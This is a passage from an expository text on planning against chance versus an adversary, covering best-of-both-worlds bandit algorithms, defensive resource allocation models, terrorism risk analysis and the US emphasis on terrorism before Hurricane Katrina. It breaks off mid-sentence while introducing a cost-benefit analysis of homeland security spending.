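In ski rental, the planner gets a forecast from an outside source. A planner who makes the same decision many times can use past results instead. Suppose the harbour hires one of two repair contractors each day and scores its loss from 0 (none) to 1 (a wasted day). It never finds out how the other contractor would have done. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. Regret here is the harbour's total loss minus the total loss it would have had if it had hired the same contractor every day, whichever of the two would have been better overall.

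If the quality of each contractor's work varies only by chance, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of days. The harbour tries both, works out which is better and then rarely checks the other. This invites trouble from an opponent, who can make the preferred contractor worse once the checks have become rare. Against an opponent, the best achievable regret grows with the square root of the number of days. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, asked whether one method could do nearly as well as possible in both cases without being told which applied. Theirs assumes chance until the results contradict it:

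1. Choose a contractor at random each day until one is clearly better.
2. Use the better one, but keep trying the other with a probability that falls over time. If the first stage took 200 days, this probability is 10% on day 1,000 and 1% on day 10,000.
3. After each day, check whether the results still look like chance. The better contractor should still be ahead by about the same margin as before, and two different estimates of each contractor's average should agree.
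4. If a check fails, switch permanently to a method designed for an adversary.

The tests have to be strict enough that an opponent who passes them can do little harm, yet a random environment must almost always pass them. Bubeck and Slivkins achieved this, with some extra logarithmic factors in their bounds.

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, removed both the tests and the extra factors. Their method keeps an estimate Lᵢ of each contractor's total loss, dividing every observed loss by the probability with which the harbour had chosen that contractor. This makes up for the days on which the harbour didn't see the contractor's work. On day t, it chooses contractor i with probability

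4/(η(Lᵢ − x))², where η = 2/√t

and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one contractor is worse by Δ a day, the gap between the estimates grows to about Δt, and the probability of choosing the worse one falls to roughly 1/(Δ²t). With Δ = 0.2, that is 2.5% on day 1,000. Added up over T days, this comes to about log T/Δ² bad choices, each costing Δ, so regret grows like log T/Δ. If the neglected contractor improves, the gap shrinks and the harbour starts choosing that contractor more often, without having to decide whether it faces an opponent.

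Zimmert and Seldin's formulas give these limits on regret for two contractors:

| Days | Limit in any environment | Limit under chance, with Δ = 0.2 | Average regret from tossing a coin every day, same case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 | 58 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 567 | 295 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,658 | 406 | 100,000 |

The benefit of a benign environment is very large after a million days, but after a hundred days the method's guarantee is worse than what the harbour would get by tossing a coin. The method may still do better than its guarantee.

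Hedging adds little regret when outcomes are random. One version of the method has an upper limit on regret whose main term is at most twice the theoretical minimum. In simulations, it did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling, a popular method for stochastic environments, when average losses were close to ½. Zimmert and Seldin also built an adversarial environment in which Thompson sampling's regret grew almost in proportion to time. The new method also handles mixed cases, where an opponent can tamper with otherwise random results. Its regret limit then rises roughly with the square root of the total tampering once that total is large.

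### What no learner can guarantee

Zimmert and Seldin's guarantee compares the harbour's average loss with that of the contractor who is best on average. A stricter standard compares the harbour's loss in each run with that of the contractor who was best in that run. In *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, Auer and Chiang (2016) proved that if a learner's regret is logarithmic when chance sets the losses, its expected regret by this stricter standard cannot also stay near the square root of time against an opponent that adapts to its choices.

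In their proof, one option has a steady reward of ½ and the other averages ⅜. A learner with such low regret must hardly try the second option for some long period. The opponent raises that option's average to ⅝ at the start of this period, and there is a real chance that the learner won't notice. If the learner begins to use it, the opponent lowers the average again. Checking more often solves the problem, but regret when rewards are random then grows like the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Bubeck and Slivkins's method makes roughly that trade.

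The conflict is worse when the harbour tries several options and then commits to one. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Best of both worlds*, show that a learner facing an opponent can hardly do better than choose at random throughout the trial period, because an option that looks poor early on may turn out best overall. If the results depend only on chance, this wastes trials. Suppose the second-best of ten options is 0.1 behind the best and the other eight are 0.5 behind. By the paper's measures of difficulty, random trials need about five times as many rounds as a method that soon drops the eight poor options. The paper also proves that, in general, no learner can achieve the best possible error rate in both environments. Its proposed method comes close to the best compromise, but a planner who will commit only once loses more by hedging than one who can keep adjusting.

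### Smaller losses, trusted baselines and late results

Two papers from October 2026 make hedging more attractive. The usual regret guarantee against an adversary depends on the number of rounds, even when losses are rare. The first paper, Zhang (2026) on multi-armed bandits, replaces the number of rounds with the best option's total loss and keeps regret logarithmic when losses occur by chance. If the better of two contractors has a total loss of only 100 over 10,000 days, the main term of the guarantee falls from about 141 to 14, before constant factors. The harbour therefore gives up less to protect itself against an adversary when one of its options has almost no losses.

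The second paper, *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), is for planners who already have an acceptable policy and don't want to lose much while looking for a better one. Its algorithm mixes the old policy with a learner's choices, in equal parts at first. The learner's share doubles when the estimates show a large enough advantage over the old policy. If the learner's own regret exceeds a set budget, the budget doubles and the process restarts with a smaller share for the learner. The expected loss relative to the old policy grows only logarithmically, even against an opponent, and the other two guarantees still hold, with extra logarithmic factors. Earlier work by Even-Dar and others had shown that some extra loss is unavoidable. The old policy must also use every component of the possible plans at least occasionally, because the learner can't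 estimate the value of a component that is never tried.

Late results do much more damage in a hostile environment than in a benign one. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives regret guarantees for both. When outcomes are random, delay adds a term that depends on how many results are outstanding at once, but against an adversary it adds the square root of the total delay. If the harbour learns the quality of each repair 50 days late, this adds about 5 when outcomes are random (with Δ = 0.2) and about 700 against an adversary over 10,000 days, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

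### Disasters that happen once

These learning methods need many rounds, so that early mistakes become a small part of the total. They also need a limit on the loss in any round, though *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes methods for losses with no maximum, provided the average of some power of the loss is finite. Finally, results have to arrive while the planner can still use them.

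A single irreversible disaster meets none of these conditions. The planner has no later round in which to recover, the loss is far larger than everything the planner could save in ordinary years, and the planner learns only from the disaster itself. If a score of 1 meant the destruction of the harbour, a regret limit of 567 over 10,000 days would be worthless.

A learner with very low regret can still be almost certain to cause a disaster. Suppose its chance of causing one is ½ in the first year, ⅓ in the second, ¼ in the third and so on. Over 99 years these risks add up to only 4.2, and the total grows logarithmically, which would be excellent in the contractor problem. But the chance of getting through all 99 years without a disaster is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × 99/100, or 1%. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* therefore sets a stricter goal, in which the total extra risk,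 not just the average per round, must approach zero as the period gets longer.

Trial and error can't achieve this because, according to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), a learner sees only whether a catastrophe occurred and never how likely it was, so a reckless year that ends well looks the same as a safe one. The proposed remedy is to let the learner ask a mentor what to do. In general, the learner must keep asking at a constant rate. Otherwise, in the worst case, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. The learner can ask less and less often if what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones and the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn. It then becomes almost as safe as the mentor, but this helps little if nobody knows how to handle the hazard.

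Committing in stages can recover some of the benefits of hedging if a warning comes before the disaster. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a threat is real, in which case it will cost the town 10,000. The town can build a complete defence for 100, or it can spend 20 on foundations and monitoring, then 90 more to finish the defence if the monitoring confirms the threat.

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
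| No defence | 500 |
| Complete defence now | 100 |
| Stages, if every warning comes in time | 24.5 |
| Stages, if 1 warning in 10 comes too late | 74 |
| Stages, if 1 warning in 5 comes too late | 124 |

Staging is the cheapest plan if no more than about 15% of warnings come too late. An asteroid discovered decades before impact would leave time to finish a defence, but a major earthquake usually gives no useful warning. An opponent who can watch the construction has a strong incentive to strike before it is finished. Against such an opponent, every warning would come too late, and the staged plan would cost 520, more than having no defence at all.

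## How the best defence differs against chance and against an opponent

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared the best ways to divide a limited protection budget among several sites when chance determines which site is hit and when an enemy chooses it. Against chance, the planner should concentrate the money on the sites where it reduces expected loss the most, but against an enemy, the planner should spread it to lower the loss at whichever site is still the most vulnerable.

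### Concentrating and spreading

Suppose the harbour town has a fuel depot worth 100, a fish market worth 60 and one unit of protection to divide between them. A full unit makes either site completely safe, and part of a unit prevents the same fraction of the damage. If the depot gets x and the market gets 1 − x, the town loses 100(1 − x) when an event strikes the depot and 60x when one strikes the market.

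A saboteur who can strike once will choose the site with the larger loss. Moving protection to the depot lowers the loss there and raises it at the market, so the larger loss is smallest when the two are equal. That happens at x = 0.625, where the town loses 37.5 whichever site the saboteur picks.

Now suppose that a storm will strike one of the sites, the depot with probability q and otherwise the market. The expected loss is

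100q(1 − x) + 60(1 − q)x = 100q − (160q − 60)x.

If q is above 0.375, the expected loss falls as x rises, so the depot should get all the protection. If q is below 0.375, the market should get it all. A storm doesn't respond to where the protection is, but a saboteur would strike the market if the depot were fully protected, and the town would lose 60.

The value q = 0.375 is also the least favourable prior for this problem. At that value, the town expects to lose 37.5 however it divides the protection. A saboteur who had to choose a target without seeing the defences would therefore strike the depot 37.5% of the time and the market, the less valuable site, 62.5% of the time.

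Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give the rule for any number of sites. If site i would lose bᵢ without protection, and each unit of protection prevents aᵢ of that loss, the best defence against an opponent is

xᵢ = (bᵢ − θ)/aᵢ,

or nothing if bᵢ is below θ. Here θ is the loss that remains at every protected site, and the planner sets it so that the protection exactly uses up the budget. Even against an opponent, then, the planner doesn't protect everything. A boathouse worth 30 would get nothing, because the saboteur could still do more damage at the depot or the market. Against chance, the planner ranks the sites by the expected loss that a unit of protection would prevent, protects the top site completely and then moves down the list. With one kind of protection, at most one site needs to end up partly protected.

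Dividing money in proportion to the value of each site is generally wrong in both cases, though planners often do it. The depot's share of 0.625 matches its share of the total value only because there are two sites and just enough protection for one. With only half a unit, the best defence against the saboteur gives 0.4375 to the depot and 0.0625 to the market, leaving a loss of 56.25 at each. A proportional split would leave a loss of 68.75 at the depot.

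Both sites' shares grow as the budget grows from half a unit to a full one, so the town could build these defences in stages without moving anything. Golany and colleagues prove that this holds whenever there is only one kind of protection, but it can fail with two. In their example, a planner posts one unit of a resource, say guards, at the larger site. When two units of a second resource arrive, say fencing, the best plan is to fence the larger site and move the guards to the smaller one. The largest loss is then 0.4, compared with 0.68 if the guards stay.

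Concentrating on one site at a time is best against chance only if each unit of protection prevents as much loss as the one before. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, assume diminishing returns instead. They use estimated property losses from terrorism in 47 US urban areas and the $675 million in federal grants they received in 2004. If an attacker who ignored defences were equally likely to strike New York or Chicago, and no other area, the best plan would divide the money between them. New York would get about $400 million and Chicago $273 million, although New York has more than three times as much to lose.

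If each extra million dollars cuts an attack's chance of success by about 1%, the best plan against a terrorist who studies the defences covers the six areas with the most to lose. It covers 25 areas if the cut is about 5%, and all 47 if protection is much more effective than that. With diminishing returns, the best plans against chance and against an opponent therefore differ only in degree.

*Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems* makes the same comparison for places with several layers of security, such as schools. In its models, illustrated with data on school shootings, it is best to put more money into the outer layers than the inner ones when chance determines the risk. Against a strategic attacker, it is best to divide the money so that the attacker has no reason to prefer one layer to another.

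### An attacker who chooses how hard to try

The saboteur in the example always strikes with full force. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let the attacker choose how much effort to make, while the defender divides spending between protection from attacks and protection from natural disasters. In one version of the model, the probability that an attack does damage is

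a/(10(a + d + c)),

where a is the attacker's effort, d is the spending on defence and c is the security the target had to begin with. If success is worth u to the attacker and each unit of effort costs 1, the attacker's best effort is

a = √(u(d + c)/10) − (d + c),

or zero if this is negative. The table shows the results for two attackers when c = 1. The last column gives the probability of damage that a planner would predict by assuming that the attacker's effort stays at its original level.

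| Value of success to the attacker | Defence | Attacker's effort | Probability of damage | Probability predicted with unchanged effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0.58 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 0 | 0% | 1.9% |
| 500 | 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 500 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 500 | 49 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |

A small defence is enough to make the first attacker give up, so it works better than the planner predicted. The second attacker doubles its effort in response to a moderate defence, so the defence still reduces the probability of damage, but by less than the planner expected. This attacker begins to lose interest only when the defence is above 11.5.

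Deterrence also gives the defender a reason to reveal its defences. Suppose the attacker values success at 25 and the defender would lose 500. If neither sees the other's choice, the formulas give a defence of about 1.3 and a small effort by the attacker. The defender's total cost, including expected damage, is about 3.7. If the defender instead builds a defence of 1.5 and shows it to the attacker, the attacker gives up and the total cost is 1.5. Secret defences can't deter completely in this model, because a defender who expected no attack would have no reason to pay for them.

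Zhuang and Bier conclude that defenders should generally advertise their investments. But according to a later model by Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts...*, secrecy can be better when neither side knows the other's capabilities or efforts.

### Attacks that move to softer targets

A *strategic threat* comes from an opponent who observes defences and redirects attacks in response. There is good evidence that terrorists often behave this way. Mathews and Lowenberg describe research by Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, who found that terrorists turned from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping after airports installed metal detectors. Patrick Brandt and Sandler later found that as governments protected official and military targets better, terrorists attacked businesses and private individuals more often.

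A defence that shifts attackers from hijacking airliners to kidnapping may still save lives, because a kidnapping usually endangers fewer people. But a planner who counted only the hijackings prevented would overestimate the benefit. When separate governments or owners protect their own property, each may also ignore the attacks it diverts to its neighbours. The neighbours then have to spend more on defence, and all of them can end up spending too much.

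Protecting a single target is worth less against an opponent who can attack a different one instead. Suppose the town has ten warehouses, each worth 100, and one unit of protection makes a warehouse completely safe. If each warehouse has a 5% chance of being destroyed by a flood each year, one unit saves 5 a year on average, however many warehouses there are. Against a saboteur who will strike one warehouse, fully protecting a single building saves nothing, because the saboteur can strike any of the other nine. Spreading the unit over all ten reduces the loss from 100 to 90. With a hundred warehouses, it would reduce the loss only to 99.

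A patrol that halved the saboteur's chance of success everywhere would reduce the expected loss to 50, whether there were ten warehouses or a hundred. Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier, in *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections*, call such measures "overarching". In simplified form, the expected loss in their model is

ρ × max over j of (Vⱼhⱼg) + Σ over k of ωₖDₖ.

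The first term covers attacks, where ρ is the probability of an attack, Vⱼ is the value of asset j, hⱼ is the chance that an attacker gets past that asset's own protection, and g is the chance of getting past the protection that all the assets share. The second term covers natural disasters, where ωₖ is the probability of disaster k and Dₖ is the total damage it would do. Better protection for one asset lowers the first term only if that asset was the most attractive target, and only until another asset becomes the most attractive. Better shared protection lowers the first term directly. Any reduction in damage lowers the second term, because the losses are added together.

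In an example from Zhuang and Bier, a second target changes how the defender should protect the first. The defender values the first target at 200 and the second at 150, while the attacker values them at 100 and 3,000. If only the first target existed, the defender would spend 1 protecting it from attack and nothing protecting it from natural disasters. With both targets present, the attacker concentrates on the second, so the defender spends 0.5 protecting the second from attack and 0.4 protecting the first from natural disasters.

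They argue that the US Department of Homeland Security may have put too much emphasis on terrorism compared with natural disasters. They criticise hardening large numbers of targets, but not measures such as intelligence and border security. The model supports the direction of this argument but not any particular budget, since they intended it to give qualitative insights. The argument also holds only if attackers' resources are limited or become more expensive as they use more. If each unit of effort or defence costs the same as the last and both sides care only about average damage, every target becomes a separate contest, and protecting one doesn't draw attacks to another. Limited resources seem the more realistic assumption for most terrorist groups.

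### Whether an attacker's choices have probabilities

Engineers usually assess the risk of a failure by multiplying its probability by its consequences. After 2001, the US government extended this method to terrorism, multiplying the probability of an attack by its chance of success and the damage it would do. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) reports that a National Research Council committee criticised the government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment for failing to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

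*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) proposes a model in which the defender decides how to prepare, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender decides how to respond. The model assigns probabilities to the remaining uncertainties, such as whether the attack works and whether anyone detects it in time. The attacker chooses based on its own objectives, so its choice can change when the defences change.

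Supporters of the older method reply that any probability expresses what the analyst knows, whether it concerns a terrorist or an earthquake. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answer that estimates of attacks can change what attackers do. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. An attacker who avoids the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting failure, will choose the third, and the ranking will be wrong because the attacker learned it. If the attacker instead tries whatever the experts think most likely to succeed, even a random ranking will appear accurate.

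Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something the defender doesn't know. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose B would put everything into defending against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and will switch to A if it wouldn't. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average:

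0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000.

Defending against both saves 576,000:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Past records can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox imagine a case in which B attacks work better than A attacks for both elite and ordinary attackers, yet the records show that 46% of A attacks succeeded and only 11% of B attacks. Elite attackers succeeded in 91% of their B attacks and 50% of their A attacks, and ordinary attackers in 10% and 5%. A has the higher overall success rate because elite attackers nearly always chose it. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and the attackers switch to B, the success rate within each group will roughly double.

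Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization over all the attack probabilities that are consistent with what the attacker might know, which amounts to using an ambiguity set for the attacker's choice. Their examples make a strong case against probabilities that ignore the attacker's reasoning, but not against probabilities altogether. The figure of 576,000 is itself an expected value, calculated from a 60% chance of attack B and a 40% chance of attack A. It improves on the first analysis because it accounts for the attacker's research.

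*Adversarial risk analysis* tries to calculate such probabilities from the attacker's point of view. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, object to the usual assumption in game theory that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, since terrorists and governments try to conceal theirs. Their method has four main steps:

1. Describe the attacker's possible aims and beliefs, with a probability for each.
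2. Draw one combination at random and work out which attack would serve that attacker best.
3. Repeat this many times. The share of draws that lead to a given attack is the probability of that attack.
4. Choose the defence with the best expected result under these probabilities.

The attacker's best choice may depend on what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender believes, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua continue this chain for as long as the defender has relevant information. They then use a deliberately vague probability and test whether the decision depends on it.

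In one example, a government must decide whether to put undercover marshals on flights. It values having marshals and no successful hijacking at 80, and having marshals but suffering a hijacking at 0. Without marshals, the values are 100 and 10. An attempted hijacking has a 10% chance of success with marshals and an 80% chance without. If p is the probability of an attempt, the expected value is 80 − 8p with marshals and 100 − 72p without, so marshals are worthwhile if p is above about 31%. A planner who treats an attempt as certain will always choose marshals. Adversarial risk analysis instead estimates p, here by combining two classes of attacker with different aims and beliefs.

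That estimate is only as good as the information about the attackers, and the method needs a lot of it. All three proposals reject treating an attacker's choice as a chance event like the weather, but they differ over how to handle what the defender still doesn't know about the attacker. A planner with good intelligence has more reason to rely on a single set of probabilities than a planner with almost none.

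### Opponents with aims of their own

A planner who uses minimax assumes that the opponent's main goal is to do the planner as much harm as possible. Real opponents may want publicity, money or a particular symbolic target. Mathews and Lowenberg show that if a government knows which of two targets a terrorist values more, it should put more security there, even if the government values the other target more.

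Suppose the town still values the depot at 100 and the market at 60, but knows that the saboteur values them at 20 and 60. If x is the depot's share of the protection, the saboteur compares 20(1 − x) for the depot with 60x for the market, and strikes the market whenever x is above 0.25. The town should therefore give the depot just over a quarter of the protection and the market the rest. The saboteur will strike the market, as it would under the minimax division, but the town will lose about 15 instead of 37.5.

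The town doesn't need to know the saboteur's aims exactly. If it is sure only that the saboteur values the depot at no more than 30, it can give the depot just over a third of the protection and limit its loss to about 20. If the depot could be worth as much as 100 to the saboteur, the town's best choice is again the minimax division. But if the town gives the depot only a third of the protection and has misjudged the saboteur, it would lose about 67 in an attack there.

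Stronger protection could attract terrorists instead of deterring them if they seek the prestige of striking a heavily guarded site. Mathews and Lowenberg mention this motive, though their own model leaves it out.

An opponent with other uses for time and money may also decide not to attack. In the town's original choice between walls, the saboteur made every year severe, so the full wall was the cheapest plan at 35 a year. Suppose instead that the saboteur won't risk an attack that does less than 50 in damage. Modest protection limits the damage to 30, so the saboteur stays away and the town pays 10 a year. If the town is wrong and the saboteur strikes every year, modest protection costs 40 a year, 5 more than the full wall.

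## What each mistake costs and when to assume an adversary

The town can mistake ordinary storms for sabotage, or sabotage for ordinary storms. If it can estimate the loss from each mistake, it can work out how likely a saboteur has to be before the worst-case plan is the better choice.

### The break-even probability

Take the plan that is best against an adversary and the plan that is best against chance, and define two costs:

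- A is the extra loss from preparing for an adversary who is not there. It equals the expected loss of the worst-case plan under chance, minus the expected loss of the chance plan.
- B is the extra loss from preparing for chance when there is an adversary. It equals the loss an adversary can inflict on the chance plan, minus the loss it can inflict on the worst-case plan.

Let p be the probability that the planner faces an adversary. The worst-case plan wastes A with probability 1 − p, and the chance plan costs an extra B with probability p. The worst-case plan therefore has the lower expected loss when pB > (1 − p)A, which rearranges to

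p > A/(A + B).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it is 50%. If missing an adversary is nine times as harmful as wrongly assuming one, it is 10%. The planner only needs to judge whether p is above or below this threshold.

The rule compares two plans, and a third may be better than both. In the wall example, with a 5% chance of a severe year, the full wall costs 30 more than doing nothing if the town faces only the weather, and 65 less if it faces a saboteur. The threshold for building it is therefore 30/95, or 32%. A town that thought a saboteur 40% likely and considered only these two plans would build the full wall, at a cost of 35. Modest protection would have an expected loss of only 22.9. Given all three plans, the town should do nothing if the probability of a saboteur is below about 10%, build modest protection if it is between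 10% and 82%, and build the full wall if it is higher.

### The depot and the market

The fuel depot and the fish market, worth 100 and 60, had one unit of protection to share. The minimax division loses 37.5 whichever site is hit. If storms hit the depot 80% of the time, the best plan against storms protects only the depot and has an expected loss of 12, so A is 37.5 − 12, or 25.5. A saboteur would do 60 of damage against that plan, so B is 60 − 37.5, or 22.5. The two plans have the same expected loss when the probability of a saboteur is 25.5/48, or about 0.53.

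| Chance that a storm hits the depot | Best plan against storms | A | B | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Protect the market | 17.5 | 62.5 | 0.22 |
| 50% | Protect the depot | 7.5 | 22.5 | 0.25 |
| 80% | Protect the depot | 25.5 | 22.5 | 0.53 |
| 100% | Protect the depot | 37.5 | 22.5 | 0.63 |

The threshold depends heavily on how predictable the storms are. If they always hit the depot, the town loses a lot by spreading its protection and should do so only if a saboteur is more likely than not. If they hit the depot 37.5% of the time, the minimax division does as well against storms as any other, so any chance of a saboteur is enough to justify it.

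The first row has a low threshold for a different reason. The storms are as lopsided as in the third row, but the plan for them leaves the more valuable site open to attack, which nearly triples B.

In this example, any compromise between the minimax plan and the best plan against storms has an expected loss between theirs, because each unit of protection moved from one site to the other changes the expected loss by the same amount. If protection has diminishing returns, a compromise can have a lower expected loss than either plan.

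### Forty-seven American cities

Shan and Zhuang calculated the cost of both mistakes for the 47 urban areas and $675 million budget described earlier. Their attacker is either strategic, striking where the remaining loss is largest, or non-strategic, choosing targets with fixed probabilities that the government knows.

It is simple to rebuild the case where unaimed attacks fall equally on New York and Chicago and each extra million dollars spent cuts an attack's chance of success by about 1%. The plan for an opponent covers six areas and limits the loss in each to $20.89 million. The plan for unaimed attacks covers only New York and Chicago and limits the loss in each to $7.53 million, but it leaves San Francisco, worth $57 million, unprotected.

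| Plan | Expected loss if the attacker ignores defences ($ million) | Loss if the attacker studies them ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| For an opponent | 20.89 | 20.89 |
| For chance | 7.53 | 57 |

A is therefore 13.36 and B is 36.11, so the break-even probability that the attacker is strategic is 13.36/49.47, or 0.27. This matches Shan and Zhuang's published result that the plan for an opponent is better unless the probability that the attacker is non-strategic is above 0.73.

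That was the highest threshold among the 12 combinations they tested at this budget of how well protection works and how many cities a non-strategic attacker might hit. In the other 11, the probability of a strategic attacker needed to justify the plan for an opponent was at most 19%. When a non-strategic attacker was equally likely to hit any of the 47 areas, the two plans were identical, because both put each dollar where the most damage remains.

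For budgets from zero to $2 billion, the threshold for assuming a strategic attacker stayed below 0.42. Shan and Zhuang acknowledge that it can exceed one half in some extreme cases. They conclude that a government with no idea which kind of attacker it faces should assume a strategic one.

A compromise is sometimes much better than either plan. If a strategic attacker is 27% likely, both plans have an expected loss of $20.9 million, while the best compromise in the same model has one of about $16.4 million. That compromise puts about $373 million into New York, $245 million into Chicago, and most of the rest into San Francisco. At 50%, the best compromise is only $0.4 million better than the plan for an opponent, and at 80% the two plans are the same.

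The actual grants in 2004 did not resemble any of these plans. New York received $47 million, Chicago received $34 million, and every other area received at least $6 million. Under the same assumption about how well protection works, a strategic attacker could have done about $258 million of damage in New York, and an attacker choosing evenly between New York and Chicago would have done $170 million on average. If the model is roughly right about the value of the targets, either mistake in the table would have cost far less than the actual grants did.

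### How far the result carries

Both plans in the study spend the full $675 million, so A measures only the loss from putting the money in the wrong places. With the full harbour wall in ordinary weather, the mistake was mostly overspending, which the study can't detect. Its figures suggest that overspending matters. New York is the most valuable target, at $413 million in property, so even perfect protection against one certain attack would save less property than the budget costs. Counting deaths could reverse that comparison, but the study compares ways of dividing a budget and doesn't assess whether the budget is worthwhile.

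Shan and Zhuang also assume that the attacker values every target as the government does. A strategic attacker therefore strikes San Francisco, where the government loses most, and this makes the plan for chance look as bad as possible. If the attacker preferred Washington, worth $36 million, the damage would be $21 million lower and the break-even probability would rise from 0.27 to 0.47.

The two kinds of attacker are also equally likely to attack. If unaimed damage happened every year but a strategic attacker struck only one year in ten, B would fall to a tenth of its value and the threshold would rise to 0.79. This matters when the unaimed damage comes from the weather, because a town can be fairly sure that it has enemies and still expect storms to cause most of its damage.

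One assumption, that the government knows exactly where unaimed attacks will fall, biases the result the other way. A government that didn't know this would gain less from the plan for chance, so A would be smaller and the case for the worst-case plan stronger. Together, these limits leave the direction of the result plausible for dividing a fixed counterterrorism budget, but they make the result a poor guide to how large that budget should be or how much should go to other hazards.

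### Terrorism and hurricanes after 2001

The United States had to decide both of those things after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It faced terrorists and hurricanes at the same time, so its planners had to divide money and attention between the two threats rather than choose which one was real. In this case, A was the damage from natural disasters that a different division would have prevented.

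GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, found that almost three of every four dollars in new grants for local emergency services in fiscal year 2005 went to three programmes with an explicit focus on terrorism. Those programmes received about $2.4 billion, compared with about $960 million for programmes that covered all hazards. Twelve of the 15 disaster scenarios that the Department of Homeland Security used for planning were terrorist attacks.

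This did not necessarily leave the country unprepared for storms, because much of the preparation for attacks also works for storms. GAO found that 30 of the department's 36 target capabilities, such as search and rescue, applied to all hazards. Five of the other six concerned preventing attacks, mainly through intelligence. Money spent on a shared capability adds little to A, since the planner would want that capability in either case.

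The emergency services were less satisfied. Of 39 departments that answered a question about the federal training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards, though GAO's interviews didn't cover a representative sample. Officials in ten departments said they were much more likely to face hurricanes, floods or wildfires than terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast a few weeks after GAO finished its report and killed more than 1,500 people. Several official inquiries linked the poor response to the emphasis on terrorism. According to WUNC's *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina* (2006), the department's own inspector general found that the focus on terrorism had left the department unable to deal with the aftermath. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA* reports that a Senate inquiry accused the Bush administration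 of focusing on terrorism at the expense of disaster preparedness.

*A Failure of Initiative*, a House select committee report, contains the clearest example. Terry Ebbert, the director of homeland security for New Orleans, asked to use federal money to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed boats for police and firefighters to use in flood rescues, but he didn't get them. In Alabama, officials said that funding rules required almost all of the state's 50 or so yearly exercises to involve terrorism.

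Federal officials replied that cities could use the grants to buy equipment for natural disasters if it would also be useful after an attack. They pointed out that grants in 2004 had paid for more than $1 billion of such equipment, mostly for communications. The disagreement was partly about how strictly to read the rules, but a city that believes it can't buy boats will be short of them even if it has misread the rules.

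The emphasis on terrorism explains only part of the disaster. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) describes failures that began well before 2001 or had little to do with terrorism. After a storm in 1998, Louisiana asked for help planning for a catastrophic hurricane, but little happened for six years. The levees had design and construction flaws. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had never built the capacity to respond to a catastrophe on this scale. Even the boat shortage was partly local, because in 2004 the city refused to pay for six boats that its fire department wanted.

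FEMA lost resources after it joined the new department in 2003. Its director, Michael Brown, said that its basic operating budget had permanently fallen by 14.8%. Brown had reason to blame others, since the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs harshly criticized his leadership, but he had complained about the cuts before the storm. In April 2005, the president of the National Emergency Management Association had also warned Congress that if the country stayed on its current course, in five years it would fail to cope with a severe hurricane season.

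*The Senate's Katrina Report Draft* (Carafano, 2006) interprets the inquiries differently, arguing that the biggest shortfall was the lack of preparation for catastrophic disasters. That would also have hurt the response to a very large terrorist attack, which suggests that the government was badly prepared even for the threat it emphasised. The evidence suggests that planning mainly for an adversary made the response to Katrina worse in some ways, so A can include lives as well as wasted money. But nobody has separated the effect of this planning on the death toll from the effects of weak levees and poor leadership.

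The Senate committee recommended an approach it called "all-hazards plus". The government would first build the capabilities that every disaster requires, such as evacuation plans and communications that survive the event. It would then add capabilities for particular threats, such as decontamination after a radiological attack or water rescue after a flood. This reduces both A and B because the shared capabilities are useful whichever threat occurs.

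### Whether the extra spending was worth it

The division of money between hazards is a separate question from the total. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, asked how many attacks the additional spending would have had to prevent to justify itself. They put the yearly increase since 2001 at $75 billion, made up of $50 billion in federal spending, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion from state and local governments. They calculate the yearly benefit as

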